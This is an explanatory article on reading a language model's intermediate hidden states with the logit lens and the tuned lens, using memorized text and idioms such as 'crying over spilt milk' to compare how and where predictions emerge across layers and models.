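# Reading memorized tokens from a language model's middle layers: the logit lens, the tuned lens and their calibration

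## Hidden states, next-token prediction and memorized text

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. The pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are neural networks that pass a text through a stack of similar layers, often several dozen. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Much of what a model learns this way is general, such as grammar. But when given the opening of a passage from its training text, a model sometimes continues it word for word, which researchers call memorization.

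The model outputs its prediction only after the final layer, but every layer produces an intermediate result, called a hidden state, that researchers can also decode into a ranking of tokens. Memorized text suits these experiments because the experimenter knows the right continuation in advance and can look for it at each layer.

### One prompt through a transformer

Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2023) use the prompt "crying over spilt ___" as an example in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*. If each of the three words is a single token, a transformer given this prompt looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary, and adds information about the token's position. All these vectors have the same length, d, which was 512 in the original transformer. In Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model,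 d is 16,384 and the vectors pass through 126 layers, according to *Transformers*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2025).

Each layer has two working parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block. Neither replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it. If h is the vector at one position before a layer, the layer computes

m = h + Attention(Norm(h), earlier positions)

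h′ = m + FeedForward(Norm(m))

where Norm is a rescaling that keeps the numbers in a convenient range. The vector h′ is the hidden state at that position after that layer. The running sum, from the token's first vector up to the last layer's additions, is the residual stream.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. At "spilt", an attention head computes a query vector from the current state and compares it with key vectors from "crying", "over" and "spilt" itself. It turns the similarities into weights that sum to 1, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values. Each layer has many heads that do this in parallel, and in models that write from left to right, no head can use information from later positions. Our example requires attention because wine, water and juice can also be spilt. Only the words "crying over" make "milk"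 the right answer, so the state at the last position needs information from them. The feed-forward block, a small two-layer network, then processes each position separately, using the information that attention has moved there.

After the last layer the model normalizes the state at "spilt" once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits u into probabilities p that sum to 1:

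pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Haviv and colleagues sketch a final distribution for this prompt with "milk" at 0.7, "blood" at 0.03, "wine" at 0.004 and "coffee" at 0.003.

A hidden state from a middle layer has the same length d as the final one, so researchers can put it through the same last steps. The logit lens, the simplest method for decoding middle layers, does this. Any procedure that turns an intermediate hidden state into a distribution over tokens is a readout. It is less obvious that the distribution means much, because training rewards the model only for what its final state predicts and does not require middle states to work with the unembedding matrix. Jurafsky and Martin note that the residual stream represents the current token, such as "spilt", in the earlier layers and usually the following one, such as "milk", in the highest.

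### Logits, ranks, perplexity and divergence

In *Large Language Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use a toy example to show how the first of these quantities are related. They reduce the vocabulary to four words and give a model the prompt "So long and thanks for".

| Next word | Logit | Probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 1 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 2 |
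| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 3 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 4 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged. A token's rank is its position in the vocabulary sorted by probability, with the most probable token at rank 1. Haviv and colleagues start at 0, so their ranks are one lower than those used here. A token can rank first and still have a low probability. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token with a probability of 0.05 has rank 1 if every other token has a lower probability.

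Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. If the model gives a text of n tokens probability P, its perplexity is P^(−1/n), which is the inverse of the probability, corrected for length. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token probability 1. If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. Picking at random among four equally likely tokens at each step would give the same perplexity.

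The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions over the same tokens differ, for instance a middle-layer readout and the model's final distribution. For a final distribution p and a readout q, it is the sum over all tokens of p × ln(p/q). If the final layer gives "milk" a probability of 0.7, the readout gives it 0.1, and all other tokens are grouped together, the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9), or about 1.03. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The measure is not symmetric, and exchanging p and q in this example gives about 0.79.

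### When a text counts as memorized

To find out whether a model has memorized a passage, the usual procedure is to prompt it with the beginning and see whether the rest comes out. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, made this precise with a memorization score. They let the model continue by greedy decoding, which takes the top-ranked token at every step, appends it to the prompt and repeats. The score is the share of positions at which the output agrees with the training text:

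score = (number of matching positions) / (length of the continuation)

A score of 1 means that the model has memorized the passage. The prompt and the continuation are each 32 tokens long, a setting that Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) kept in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, which covers twenty models. To score 1, the correct token must rank first at all 32 positions of the continuation, regardless of its probability.

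Biderman and colleagues illustrate the score with invented examples that also show its limitations. In one, the training text has a patient called Jane Doe who lives in the United States, and the model writes that John Doe lives in the United Kingdom. The score is 0.7, although the private details are wrong. In another, the model inserts one extra word early on and then reproduces the phrase "on trial for tax" one place late. Every token after the extra word counts as a miss, so the score is 0.3. The number 32 reflects a limit on compute rather than a theory of memory. Running all the training text through a model once takes about a third as much compute as training it, and Biderman and colleagues wanted to test seven stages of training, so they examined only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence.

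Haviv and colleagues look for idioms that a model could hardly complete without memorization, rather than defining memorization itself. They set two conditions. The prompt must have a single correct target whatever the surrounding text, which rules out "to get there fast, you can take this ___", where "highway", "train" and "advice" would all do. It must also be irreducible, meaning that cutting or changing any part of it leaves the target no longer unique. "It's raining cats and ___" fails here because a model might reach "dogs" from "cats" alone. "Crying over spilt ___" passes because neither "crying over" nor "over spilt" has much to do with milk. A model that completes such a prompt correctly has very probably recalled the phrase.

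These conditions depend only on the text, so the same idioms can be used for every model, whereas each model has its own list of passages that pass the 32-token test. An idiom tests one token that has to come from memory. In a 32-token passage, many tokens follow from grammar or from the words just before, and a model may need memory for only a few of them. Long passages are also often far from irreducible. Chen and colleagues found that, in some model families, half the prompt or less was frequently enough to produce the same continuation.

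*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the strict test is a robust definition of memorization. The researchers drew passages from the list that Biderman and colleagues had published for Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. When they repeated the test on the same models, around 10 to 20% of the passages failed, though the samples were small, with 32 sequences in each group. Only a small fraction of tokens had changed, and the researchers suspect slight numerical differences in hardware and software. This is plausible because a rounding error can swap two tokens that are almost tied for first place, and one swap in 32 is enough to fail. If each token had an independent chance of only 0.5% of flipping, about 15% of passages would fail. The researchers also found that the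 test is slow to register learning. After 10,000 training steps, the one-billion-parameter Pythia already ranked more than 80% of the tokens in its memorized passages first, but many of those passages still failed the test.

A test for exact matches can miss text that most people would call memorized. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) includes a passage whose exact wording had zero probability under the sampling method used, while versions within five token edits of it had a combined probability of 0.863.

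The opposite mistake is to count text as memorized when a fluent model could have guessed it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is with OLMo 2 32B, another model with public training data. The study compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the model's training text with 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff, each with a 50-token prompt. When the model had to produce only the next 10 tokens, it succeeded on 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so about 24% of the apparent memorization could be explained by guessing. With 50 tokens to produce, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the second figure came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data. Cooper and colleagues did not test 32 tokens. The steep fall between 10 and 50 suggests that false positives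 are uncommon at that length, but it doesn't establish a rate.

They propose replacing the fixed test with one that asks whether a model gives a passage a higher probability than it gives comparable text it has never seen. For 50-token stretches of books in Llama 3.1 70B, the threshold was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens is a geometric mean of 0.38 per token, or a perplexity of 2.6. By this standard the model has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, though only 12.3% of the book would come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that meets both requirements. The gap between the two percentages matters when comparing memorized passages with "unmemorized" ones layer by layer. A passage that fails the 32-token test may still have had a strong effect on the model, and a control group made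 of such passages will make the difference between the groups harder to detect.

### Why the depth of recall matters

For many purposes it is enough to know that a model reproduces a text. Examining its layers becomes useful when the output could have more than one cause. For example, a model may complete "it's raining cats and ___" with "dogs" because it recalled the phrase or because it associated two common pets. Haviv and colleagues argue from their idiom experiment that recall follows a characteristic pattern through the layers. If so, that pattern could help distinguish recall from association.

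Memorization also matters in practice. Training text scraped from the web contains names, telephone numbers, addresses and a great deal of copyrighted writing, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that an adversary can extract some of the personal information from a finished model. Retraining a large model to remove a few passages is expensive, so it would help to know which parameters to change instead. Eichin and colleagues ranked the parameters of the one-billion-parameter Pythia, excluding the embeddings, by how much each had helped the model learn the memorized passages, then set a tiny fraction of these parameters to zero. The model could then reproduce almost none of the sampled passages, while its predictions on other text got only slightly worse. They caution that the effects on the model's other abilities remain unclear.

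Their method needs copies of the model saved during training, and it finds parameters rather than the point in the computation where the continuation appears. A readout needs only the finished model and a prompt, but it may not correctly identify the layer where a memorized continuation takes shape. A hidden state might already determine "milk" in a form that the unembedding matrix does not pick up, or "milk" might rank first at a layer whose output the rest of the model hardly uses.

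## Decoding a middle layer with the model's own output matrix

The logit lens applies the model's own final normalization and unembedding matrix to the hidden state after a middle layer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*. The method needs no training, unlike some later readouts.

### What the method leaves out

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final state equals the state after any earlier layer plus everything the later layers add. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the logit lens from this fact. Let hₖ be the hidden state after layer k, Fₖ₊₁ to Fₙ the updates that the remaining layers add, and W the unembedding matrix. Then

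final logits = Norm(hₖ + Fₖ₊₁ + Fₖ₊₂ + … + Fₙ) W

This is exact. Setting all the later updates to zero gives the logit lens:

logit lens(hₖ) = Norm(hₖ) W

Applying the logit lens to "crying over spilt" at layer 10 of a 24-layer model is the same as switching off layers 11 to 24 and looking at the output. This equivalence holds for models that normalize the input of each block, as nearly all current ones do. Some transformers normalize the running sum after each addition, so even with the later layers switched off, the state would still have to pass through their normalizations. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies a chess-playing network of this kind. It adapts the lens by zeroing the later updates and keeping the later normalizations, but leaves out the learned constants that those normalizations would add.

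Replacing the later layers' updates with zero is reasonable only if those updates average about zero over many texts. Belrose and colleagues call the choice somewhat arbitrary, because a model might come to depend on its later layers adding roughly the same vector every time, and the lens would leave that vector out.

The lens also assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. The direction that the unembedding matrix converts into a high score for "milk" must already stand for "milk" at layer 10. As nostalgebraist pointed out, this need not be true, because each layer could first rotate the whole vector. Such a model could make exactly the same predictions as GPT-2, but its middle layers would decode to nonsense.

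According to nostalgebraist, real models keep similar coordinates from layer to layer because each layer only adds to its input, which leaves the coordinates alone unless training favours changing them. Training also usually penalizes large parameters, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Belrose and colleagues found some support for shared coordinates when they deleted the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time. Only deleting the first layer did serious damage, which would be surprising if neighbouring layers used unrelated coordinates. But the logit lens removes all the later layers together, and small differences between neighbouring layers could add up.

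### What nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2

*interpreting GPT* mainly used the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, 1,600 numbers in each hidden state and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. nostalgebraist gave the model part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract and printed the top-ranked token at every other layer. The first few layers sometimes produced nonsense. Later layers produced words of the right general kind, then better guesses, and the distribution was often close to the final one long before the last layer.

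The readouts converge on the model's final output, whether or not it is correct. After "an aut", for example, an early layer ranked "oreceptor" highest, but later layers ranked "oregressive" highest, which correctly completes "autoregressive". After "model with 175", the top token was "million" in an early layer and a comma in the final output, although the text continued with "billion".

Some tokens become the model's top guess at much earlier layers than others. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes a twelve-layer model in which "Lincoln" is the top guess after "Abraham" at the first layer, whereas "second", in a prompt about the speed of light, becomes the top guess only at the last. Over 204,800 tokens of text, the logit lens ranked the correct next token first 0.7% of the time before any layer had run, 8.6% after six layers, 22.7% after nine and 39.0% after all twelve, so most of the improvement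 came in the last six layers.

Copying also appeared late in GPT-2. nostalgebraist tried a prompt that contained "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say". The model predicted "plasma", but the word became the lens's top prediction only in the very last layers. The model must have kept the information until then in a form that the lens did not show. nostalgebraist warned of this in the original post and chose the word "lens" because the method extracts only part of what the hidden states contain.

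### An early state in the final normalization

In GPT-2 and similar models the final normalization is more than a change of units. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) writes it out in full. In slightly simpler notation, it is

Norm(h) = g × (h − mean(h)) / s(h) + b

where mean(h) is the average of the numbers in the state, s(h) is their standard deviation, and g and b are a learned scale and offset for each coordinate. Many newer models, including the Llama family, omit the mean and the offset b. Training fits g and b to final states only.

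Dividing by s(h) removes differences in the overall size of hidden states, which can be large. In a post titled *residual stream norms grow exponentially*, StefanHex and TurnTrout found that the length of the hidden states in the largest GPT-2 grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. In a normal run, the model divides what the first five layers contributed by the spread of the much larger final state. The lens divides it by the small spread of the early state, so the same contribution counts for several times as much. An early readout can therefore look confident even though it lacks most of what later layers contribute. In some models from EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia and GPT-Neo, the hidden states instead shrink over part of the network.

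A constant offset in the state causes a different problem. Suppose a state has only four coordinates, g is 1 and b is 0. The information about the next token is (1, −1, 0, 0), but at this layer every state also contains the constant (0, 0, 3, −3), which later layers remove. The final normalization turns the information alone into (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0). With the constant present, it produces (0.45, −0.45, 1.34, −1.34). The information about the next token has shrunk by two thirds, and tokens whose columns in the unembedding matrix point along the third coordinate get higher scores whatever the prompt. Real states often contain a few coordinates with very high variance, spread unevenly across the layers, and these can distort the readout in a similar way. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) attributes the mostly uncommon tokens at the top of early readouts to this last stage of decoding.

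Some descriptions of the logit lens omit the normalization. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, defines the logit lens as the hidden state times the unembedding matrix. Under that formula, an early hidden state with small values gives small logits and a flat distribution, even if the same state would give a sharp distribution after normalization. Probabilities from two papers are comparable only if both handled normalization in the same way.

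### Models on which the lens fails

The good results on GPT-2 did not carry over to every model. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on GPT-Neo, an open family of models from EleutherAI, and got little useful information from it. The proposed repair was to keep the last layer and run it directly on the middle state:

extended logit lens(hₖ) = Norm(hₖ + Fₙ(hₖ)) W

This restores one of the missing updates, including any constant that the last layer usually adds, but the last layer now receives a kind of input it was not trained on. In a note added to the original post, nostalgebraist wrote that the variant "dramatically helps" with some models. Belrose and colleagues considered it only partly successful. In their example, GPT-Neo-2.7B was given the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32.

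They also got poor results from BLOOM, a large multilingual model family, and from OPT-125M, a small model released by Meta. In more than half the layers of these models, the top token was often the input token. After "crying over spilt", such a readout would give "spilt" rather than "milk".

This echo makes it harder to find where memorized text appears. While the input token ranks first, the correct continuation cannot, so it may reach rank 1 late for reasons unrelated to recall. Recall can also appear to happen too early when a phrase repeats a word, as in "knock knock", because an echo of the first "knock" looks exactly like a correct prediction of the second.

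Sharing a matrix between input and output is not enough by itself to keep the input token in first place as its vector passes through the layers. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into scores, so a vector that has not changed since the input decodes to roughly the token it came from. Yet the input token drops out of first place almost immediately. nostalgebraist found that it still often stayed at a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257, and that "plasma" was unusually well preserved.

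Sharing the matrix does not generally make early layers easier to decode. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compares versions of OLMo-1B with shared and separate matrices. Even after a trained correction like the tuned lens's, predictions decoded at the input diverged from the final prediction by about 9.2 bits with a shared matrix and 7.0 bits with separate ones.

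An experiment on a much larger model shows how late the logit lens can detect information. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters and 78 layers. They trained only a small adapter between the two, then gave the model a picture of a dog on grass. Under the logit lens, the parts of the picture showing the dog decoded to "grass" in the early layers, and "dog" began to outrank it only in the middle layers. It looked as if the language model had gradually identified what was in the picture.

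To check this, Lee and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell the object from the background, using only what the adapter passed to the model's first layer. It scored 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and all 78 layers together improved on that by at most 0.03. The distinction was available before the language model processed the input, but in coordinates that the unembedding matrix could not convert into the right word. Telling an object from its background is easier than naming it, so the classifier alone does not prove that the input already encoded "dog". With the Jacobian lens, a readout that takes the later layers into account, the dog did decode to "dog" by layer 12.

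### Different curves in different models

Even where the lens gives sensible tokens, the probability of an answer can rise in quite different ways from one model to another. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, showed what this means for DoLa, a method that uses the logit lens to make models more truthful. DoLa rests on the idea that factual knowledge builds up gradually, so a true answer should gain more probability in the later layers than a false one. It finds the earlier layer whose readout differs most from the final distribution, then scores each plausible token by

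log(final probability / earlier probability)

The original study of DoLa tested only the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models with TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test with false answers that people often believe. Accuracy rose from 26% to 32% for Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B. Five other models showed no change and three got worse, including Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 44% to 39%. These are the best results from all the settings they tried, which favors DoLa.

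The layerwise curves suggest why it failed. The probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers both stayed low until the same layer, where they began to rise sharply. An earlier layer that gives almost no probability to either answer is little help in choosing between them. The curves also varied between models, so there is no particular reason to expect a rule that suits the original Llama to suit Qwen or OLMo.

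Newer models vary at least as much. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) measures how often the model's final top token is among the top three in a middle-layer readout. In Qwen2.5-Omni this rate reached 40% in the middle layers. In Kimi-Audio it stayed at zero until layer 19, then climbed sharply at layer 21 and soon approached 100%. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) uses a "loudness" score meant to measure how strongly a signal registers in a readout. Under the logit lens, loudness peaked at layer 13 in GPT-OSS-20B. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B it was flat from layer 0 to layer 33, so the location of its highest value gave no information about depth.

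GPT-2 may be unusually favourable to the logit lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compares the logit lens with the Jacobian lens on the two smallest GPT-2 models and finds that the logit lens did better at 33 of the 34 layers tested. A claim that memorized text appears two thirds of the way up a network therefore needs checking in each new model, preferably with more than one readout.

### Current use

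The logit lens is still common in 2026, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) teaches it but warns that early layers may be noisy. Many researchers now use only part of its output. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, restricts the analysis to the last ten layers. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) applies the lens to models that classify news by answering A or B. In the middle layers, the top token was often an ordinary word instead of A or B, so the study relies on the upper layers.

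The logit lens can also be preferable to a trained readout. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses it to measure how close each state is to one from which the model could output the answer directly. A trained correction would compensate for work that the later layers still have to do, making the state appear closer than it is.

Users of the lens are now more careful about what they infer from a decoded token. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) notes that the lens cannot detect computation in attention patterns or in directions that do not affect the vocabulary scores. Barez and colleagues regard decoded tokens as, at most, information recoverable from a hidden state, and the model may or may not use that information. To test whether it does, *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) combines the lens with interventions, altering a hidden state and observing the effect on later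 computation.

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool that lets people without technical training read a model's internal states with the logit lens and copy them between prompts. For a prompt about the Eiffel Tower in one example, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the state at "Tower" after layer 20. They copied that state into a run of the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model had previously completed with "Rome". The model then answered "Paris", even though the logit lens had ranked "France" first.

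## The tuned lens: a trained translation for each layer

The tuned lens extends the logit lens by passing each layer's hidden state through a map trained for that layer before applying the final normalization and the unembedding matrix. Belrose and colleagues designed it to avoid two assumptions behind the logit lens: that the later layers' updates average about zero, and that all layers use the same coordinates. Training updates only these maps, not the language model.

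### An offset and a change of coordinates

The first correction adds a learned constant bₖ to every hidden state at layer k, to stand in for whatever the later layers usually add:

debiased lens(hₖ) = Norm(hₖ + bₖ) W

In the earlier example, every state contained the constant (0, 0, 3, −3). An offset of (0, 0, −3, 3) would cancel this constant before the normalization, so it would no longer weaken the information about the next token.

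An offset moves all states by the same amount. It can't help if the layer represents "milk" along a different direction from the one that the unembedding matrix turns into a high score for "milk". Belrose and colleagues call such changes between layers representational drift. To look for it, they compared the covariance matrices of hidden states at different layers of Pythia 12B. A covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies over many texts and which coordinates vary together. The similarity of two such matrices C and D is

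similarity = Σ CᵢⱼDᵢⱼ / √(Σ Cᵢⱼ² × Σ Dᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all entries. Two matrices that differ only in overall scale have a similarity of 1, so the mere growth of hidden states from layer to layer does not count as drift.

Two of the very high-variance coordinates mentioned earlier, known as "rogue dimensions", appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B and dominate the comparison of covariances. Removing such a coordinate from a model can drastically harm its predictions. When Belrose and colleagues left the two coordinates out of the comparison, they found a smoother pattern, in which the covariances of two layers were less similar the further apart the layers were. The covariance often changes sharply at the final layer. This is a problem for the logit lens, because it takes an output matrix that the model learned to use only with final states and applies it to earlier ones.

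Drifting covariances don't prove that "milk" has moved to a new direction. They would also drift if later layers added new information along unused directions and left the old information where it was. Better evidence comes from adding a matrix that could undo a change of coordinates and seeing whether the readout improves. With that matrix, Aₖ, the formula for the tuned lens is complete:

tuned lens(hₖ) = Norm(Aₖhₖ + bₖ) W

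The pair (Aₖ, bₖ) is the translator for layer k. The largest GPT-2 has hidden states of 1,600 numbers, so Aₖ has 2.56 million entries. Learning a separate unembedding matrix for each layer would instead require about 80 million entries per layer. Belrose and colleagues tried this and found that it needed considerably more training and often ended with a worse perplexity.

### Milk and wine in two dimensions

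A toy model shows what the matrix can do that the offset cannot. Its hidden states have two coordinates, its vocabulary has three tokens, and it has no normalization. The columns of the unembedding matrix are (2, 0) for "milk", (0, 2) for "wine" and (−1, −1) for "the". After "crying over spilt", the state at a middle layer is (0.2, 1.5). A translator that swaps the two coordinates turns this state into (1.5, 0.2).

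| Token | Logit, logit lens | Probability, logit lens | Logit after the swap | Probability after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| milk | 0.4 | 0.07 | 3.0 | 0.92 |
| wine | 3.0 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| the | −1.7 | 0.01 | −1.7 | 0.01 |

For this prompt alone, an offset of (1.3, −1.3) would work as well as the swap, since it also produces (1.5, 0.2). But suppose another prompt, which the model completes with "wine", has the state (1.5, 0.2) at the same layer. The swap gives "wine" 0.92, while the offset moves the state to (2.8, −1.1) and gives "milk" more than 0.99. No single offset can put the right word first for both prompts.

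*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses a translator that falls between these two. It studies function vectors, directions that make a model perform a task when added to its hidden states, and tests whether a readout can turn them into sensible words. Its version of the tuned lens can stretch or shrink each coordinate but cannot mix coordinates, so it could not exchange the two axes in the toy model. The paper argues that this restriction makes a failed readout stronger evidence that the information is not there in readable form. That seems backwards to me, since a restricted translator may fail only because the information needed rotating.

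The stronger negative result would be a failure of a translator that was free to rotate the state.

### Training against the model's own output

Training adjusts each translator to make its readout match the model's final prediction. The loss at layer k is

KL(final distribution ‖ tuned lens distribution)

averaged over positions in the training texts. If the final layer of the toy model gives "milk" 0.92, "wine" 0.07 and "the" 0.01, the divergence is about 2.2 for the logit lens and zero for the translator that swaps the axes.

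The lens is trained to match the model's own output, not the word that actually comes next in the text. Suppose a model wrongly completes "crying over spilt" with "wine". Training on the true next word would push the lens towards "milk" wherever the hidden state held any clue to it. The readout would then show what a separately trained classifier could extract from the layer, even if the model never made that prediction. Training on the model's output does not reward the lens for predicting the text better than the model does.

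Every translator starts as the identity, which leaves the state unchanged, so an untrained tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained the translators for 250 steps of 2¹⁸ tokens each, about 65.5 million tokens in total. Where possible, they used text from the validation set of the model's original training, cut into chunks of 2,048 tokens. They optimized with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, using a learning rate that started at 1.0 and fell linearly. Training a full set of translators takes less than an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs. The researchers also released trained lenses for commonly used models.

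Recent studies have kept much of this recipe. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses the same number of steps and tokens, and checks that identity translators reproduce the logit lens. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), which applies the method to models of protein sequences, trains for 250 steps when hidden states have fewer than 1,000 numbers, 500 steps when they have up to 2,000, and as many as 750 beyond that. Training longer for larger states makes sense because doubling the length of the state quadruples the number of entries in the matrix.

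### Whether the translator found the prediction or made it

In the toy model, the translator raised the probability of "milk" from 0.07 to 0.92. The model may already have been predicting "milk" at this layer. If the second coordinate represents "milk" here, and later layers only move its value to the first coordinate, then the translator's swap converts the model's own prediction into the final layer's coordinates.

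But the second coordinate might encode only that the text contains the phrase "crying over spilt", and a later feed-forward block might use that to recall "milk". A high value of the coordinate would still go with "milk" in the final output on the training texts, so training could produce the same matrix. The translator would then be recalling "milk" itself, several layers before the model does, and we couldn't tell the two cases apart from the readout.

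Training the lens to match the model's output keeps it from learning facts the model hasn't learned, but still rewards it for anticipating whatever the later layers will reliably compute. Barez and colleagues warn that the learned maps may therefore hide intermediate steps, and cite evidence that the tuned lens skips such steps more aggressively than the logit lens. Suppose a model must identify a country before naming its capital. Its middle layers might represent "France" before later layers produce "Paris". At every layer, the loss rewards the tuned lens only for predicting "Paris", even where the layer represents "France".

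The translator works on one position at a time, so it cannot retrieve information from earlier words as attention does. Its matrix only adds up contributions, so it cannot count a feature as evidence for "milk" when a second feature is present and as evidence against it otherwise. However, the translator can still do simple recall, which is a problem for studying memorization. A matrix can map the direction that represents a phrase to the direction for the phrase's last word.

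*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tested whether the tuned lens predicts common tokens in early layers because of how it was trained. In the early layers of Pythia 6.9B, the lens mostly ranked very common tokens first. These tokens weigh heavily in the KL loss, so the translators might have learned to decode them at the expense of other tokens. The researchers trained a new lens in which "the" contributed a thousandth as much to the loss as before, which gave it about the influence of a much rarer word. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers, so its weight in the loss was not the cause. The experiment changed the weight of only one very common word, so it doesn't rule out that a translator could anticipate a rare word such as "milk".

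### Perplexity and transfer

Belrose and colleagues tested the lenses on 16.4 million tokens not used for training. In the Pythia models and in GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger model with the same architecture and training data, the tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout the network. Its results also varied less between separately trained models. It had a much smaller marginal bias, meaning that the average probability it gave each token was closer to the final layer's average. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced interpretable predictions well before layer 21, the first layer where the logit lens did.

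The researchers ran both lenses on BLOOM 560M, with and without the model's last layer, which the extended logit lens keeps. The tuned lens had substantially lower perplexity in both cases, so its translator corrects something that the last layer alone does not.

The lens is trained to imitate the final layer, which predicts text well, so lower perplexity is close to the training objective. Lower perplexity shows that a linear map can extract a good prediction from a middle layer's state, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses that state the way the lens does. Belrose and colleagues examined that question separately with causal basis extraction, which searches for the directions that most affect a readout.

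To study drift further, the researchers applied translators trained at one layer of Pythia 12B to other layers and measured the increase in cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. The increase was usually modest between nearby layers. Across pairs of layers, its rank correlation with the similarity of their covariances was −0.78, so translators tended to transfer better between layers whose states varied in similar ways. Distance alone could account for much of that correlation, because neighbouring layers tend to have both similar covariances and small increases in cross-entropy.

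A translator trained on layers with the two rogue dimensions did worse on layers without them than one trained without them did on layers that had them. The distance between layers cannot explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. The first translator presumably depended on coordinates that were missing from the earlier states.

Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by further training LLaMA. Belrose and colleagues combined LLaMA's translators with Vicuna's own unembedding matrix and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna. On general text, the transferred lens increased the divergence from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte. On conversations between people and an assistant, they found no significant difference. Fine-tuning had apparently made little change to the coordinates that the lens uses. One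 pair of models from 2023 is weak evidence about chat models that have had far more additional training, but the comparison is easy to repeat.

### When training the lens changes the result

*Darkness Visible* also tried a tuned lens on its twelve-layer model, GPT-2 Small. The table compares how often the tuned lens and the logit lens ranked the correct next token first.

| Layers completed | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
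|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The tuned lens scores about six to eight points higher than the logit lens through most of the network. After six layers it does roughly as well as the logit lens after eight. But both lenses improve quickly over the eighth, ninth and tenth layers, so they show most of the progress in GPT-2 Small happening in similar places.

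The effect was much larger in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026). That study used a twelve-layer, 125-million-parameter model whose internal units are built to behave like readable yes-or-no detectors. In the middle layers, a trained lens raised decoding accuracy to between 0.30 and 0.36, from about 0.05 to 0.08 with the logit lens.

Oskin also gave the model the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which it completed with "worst". The logit lens showed words related to the answer only from layer 9, counting from zero, while the tuned lens showed them from layer 3. A feed-forward unit at layer 3 promoted "worst", and one at layer 5 decoded to "opposite".

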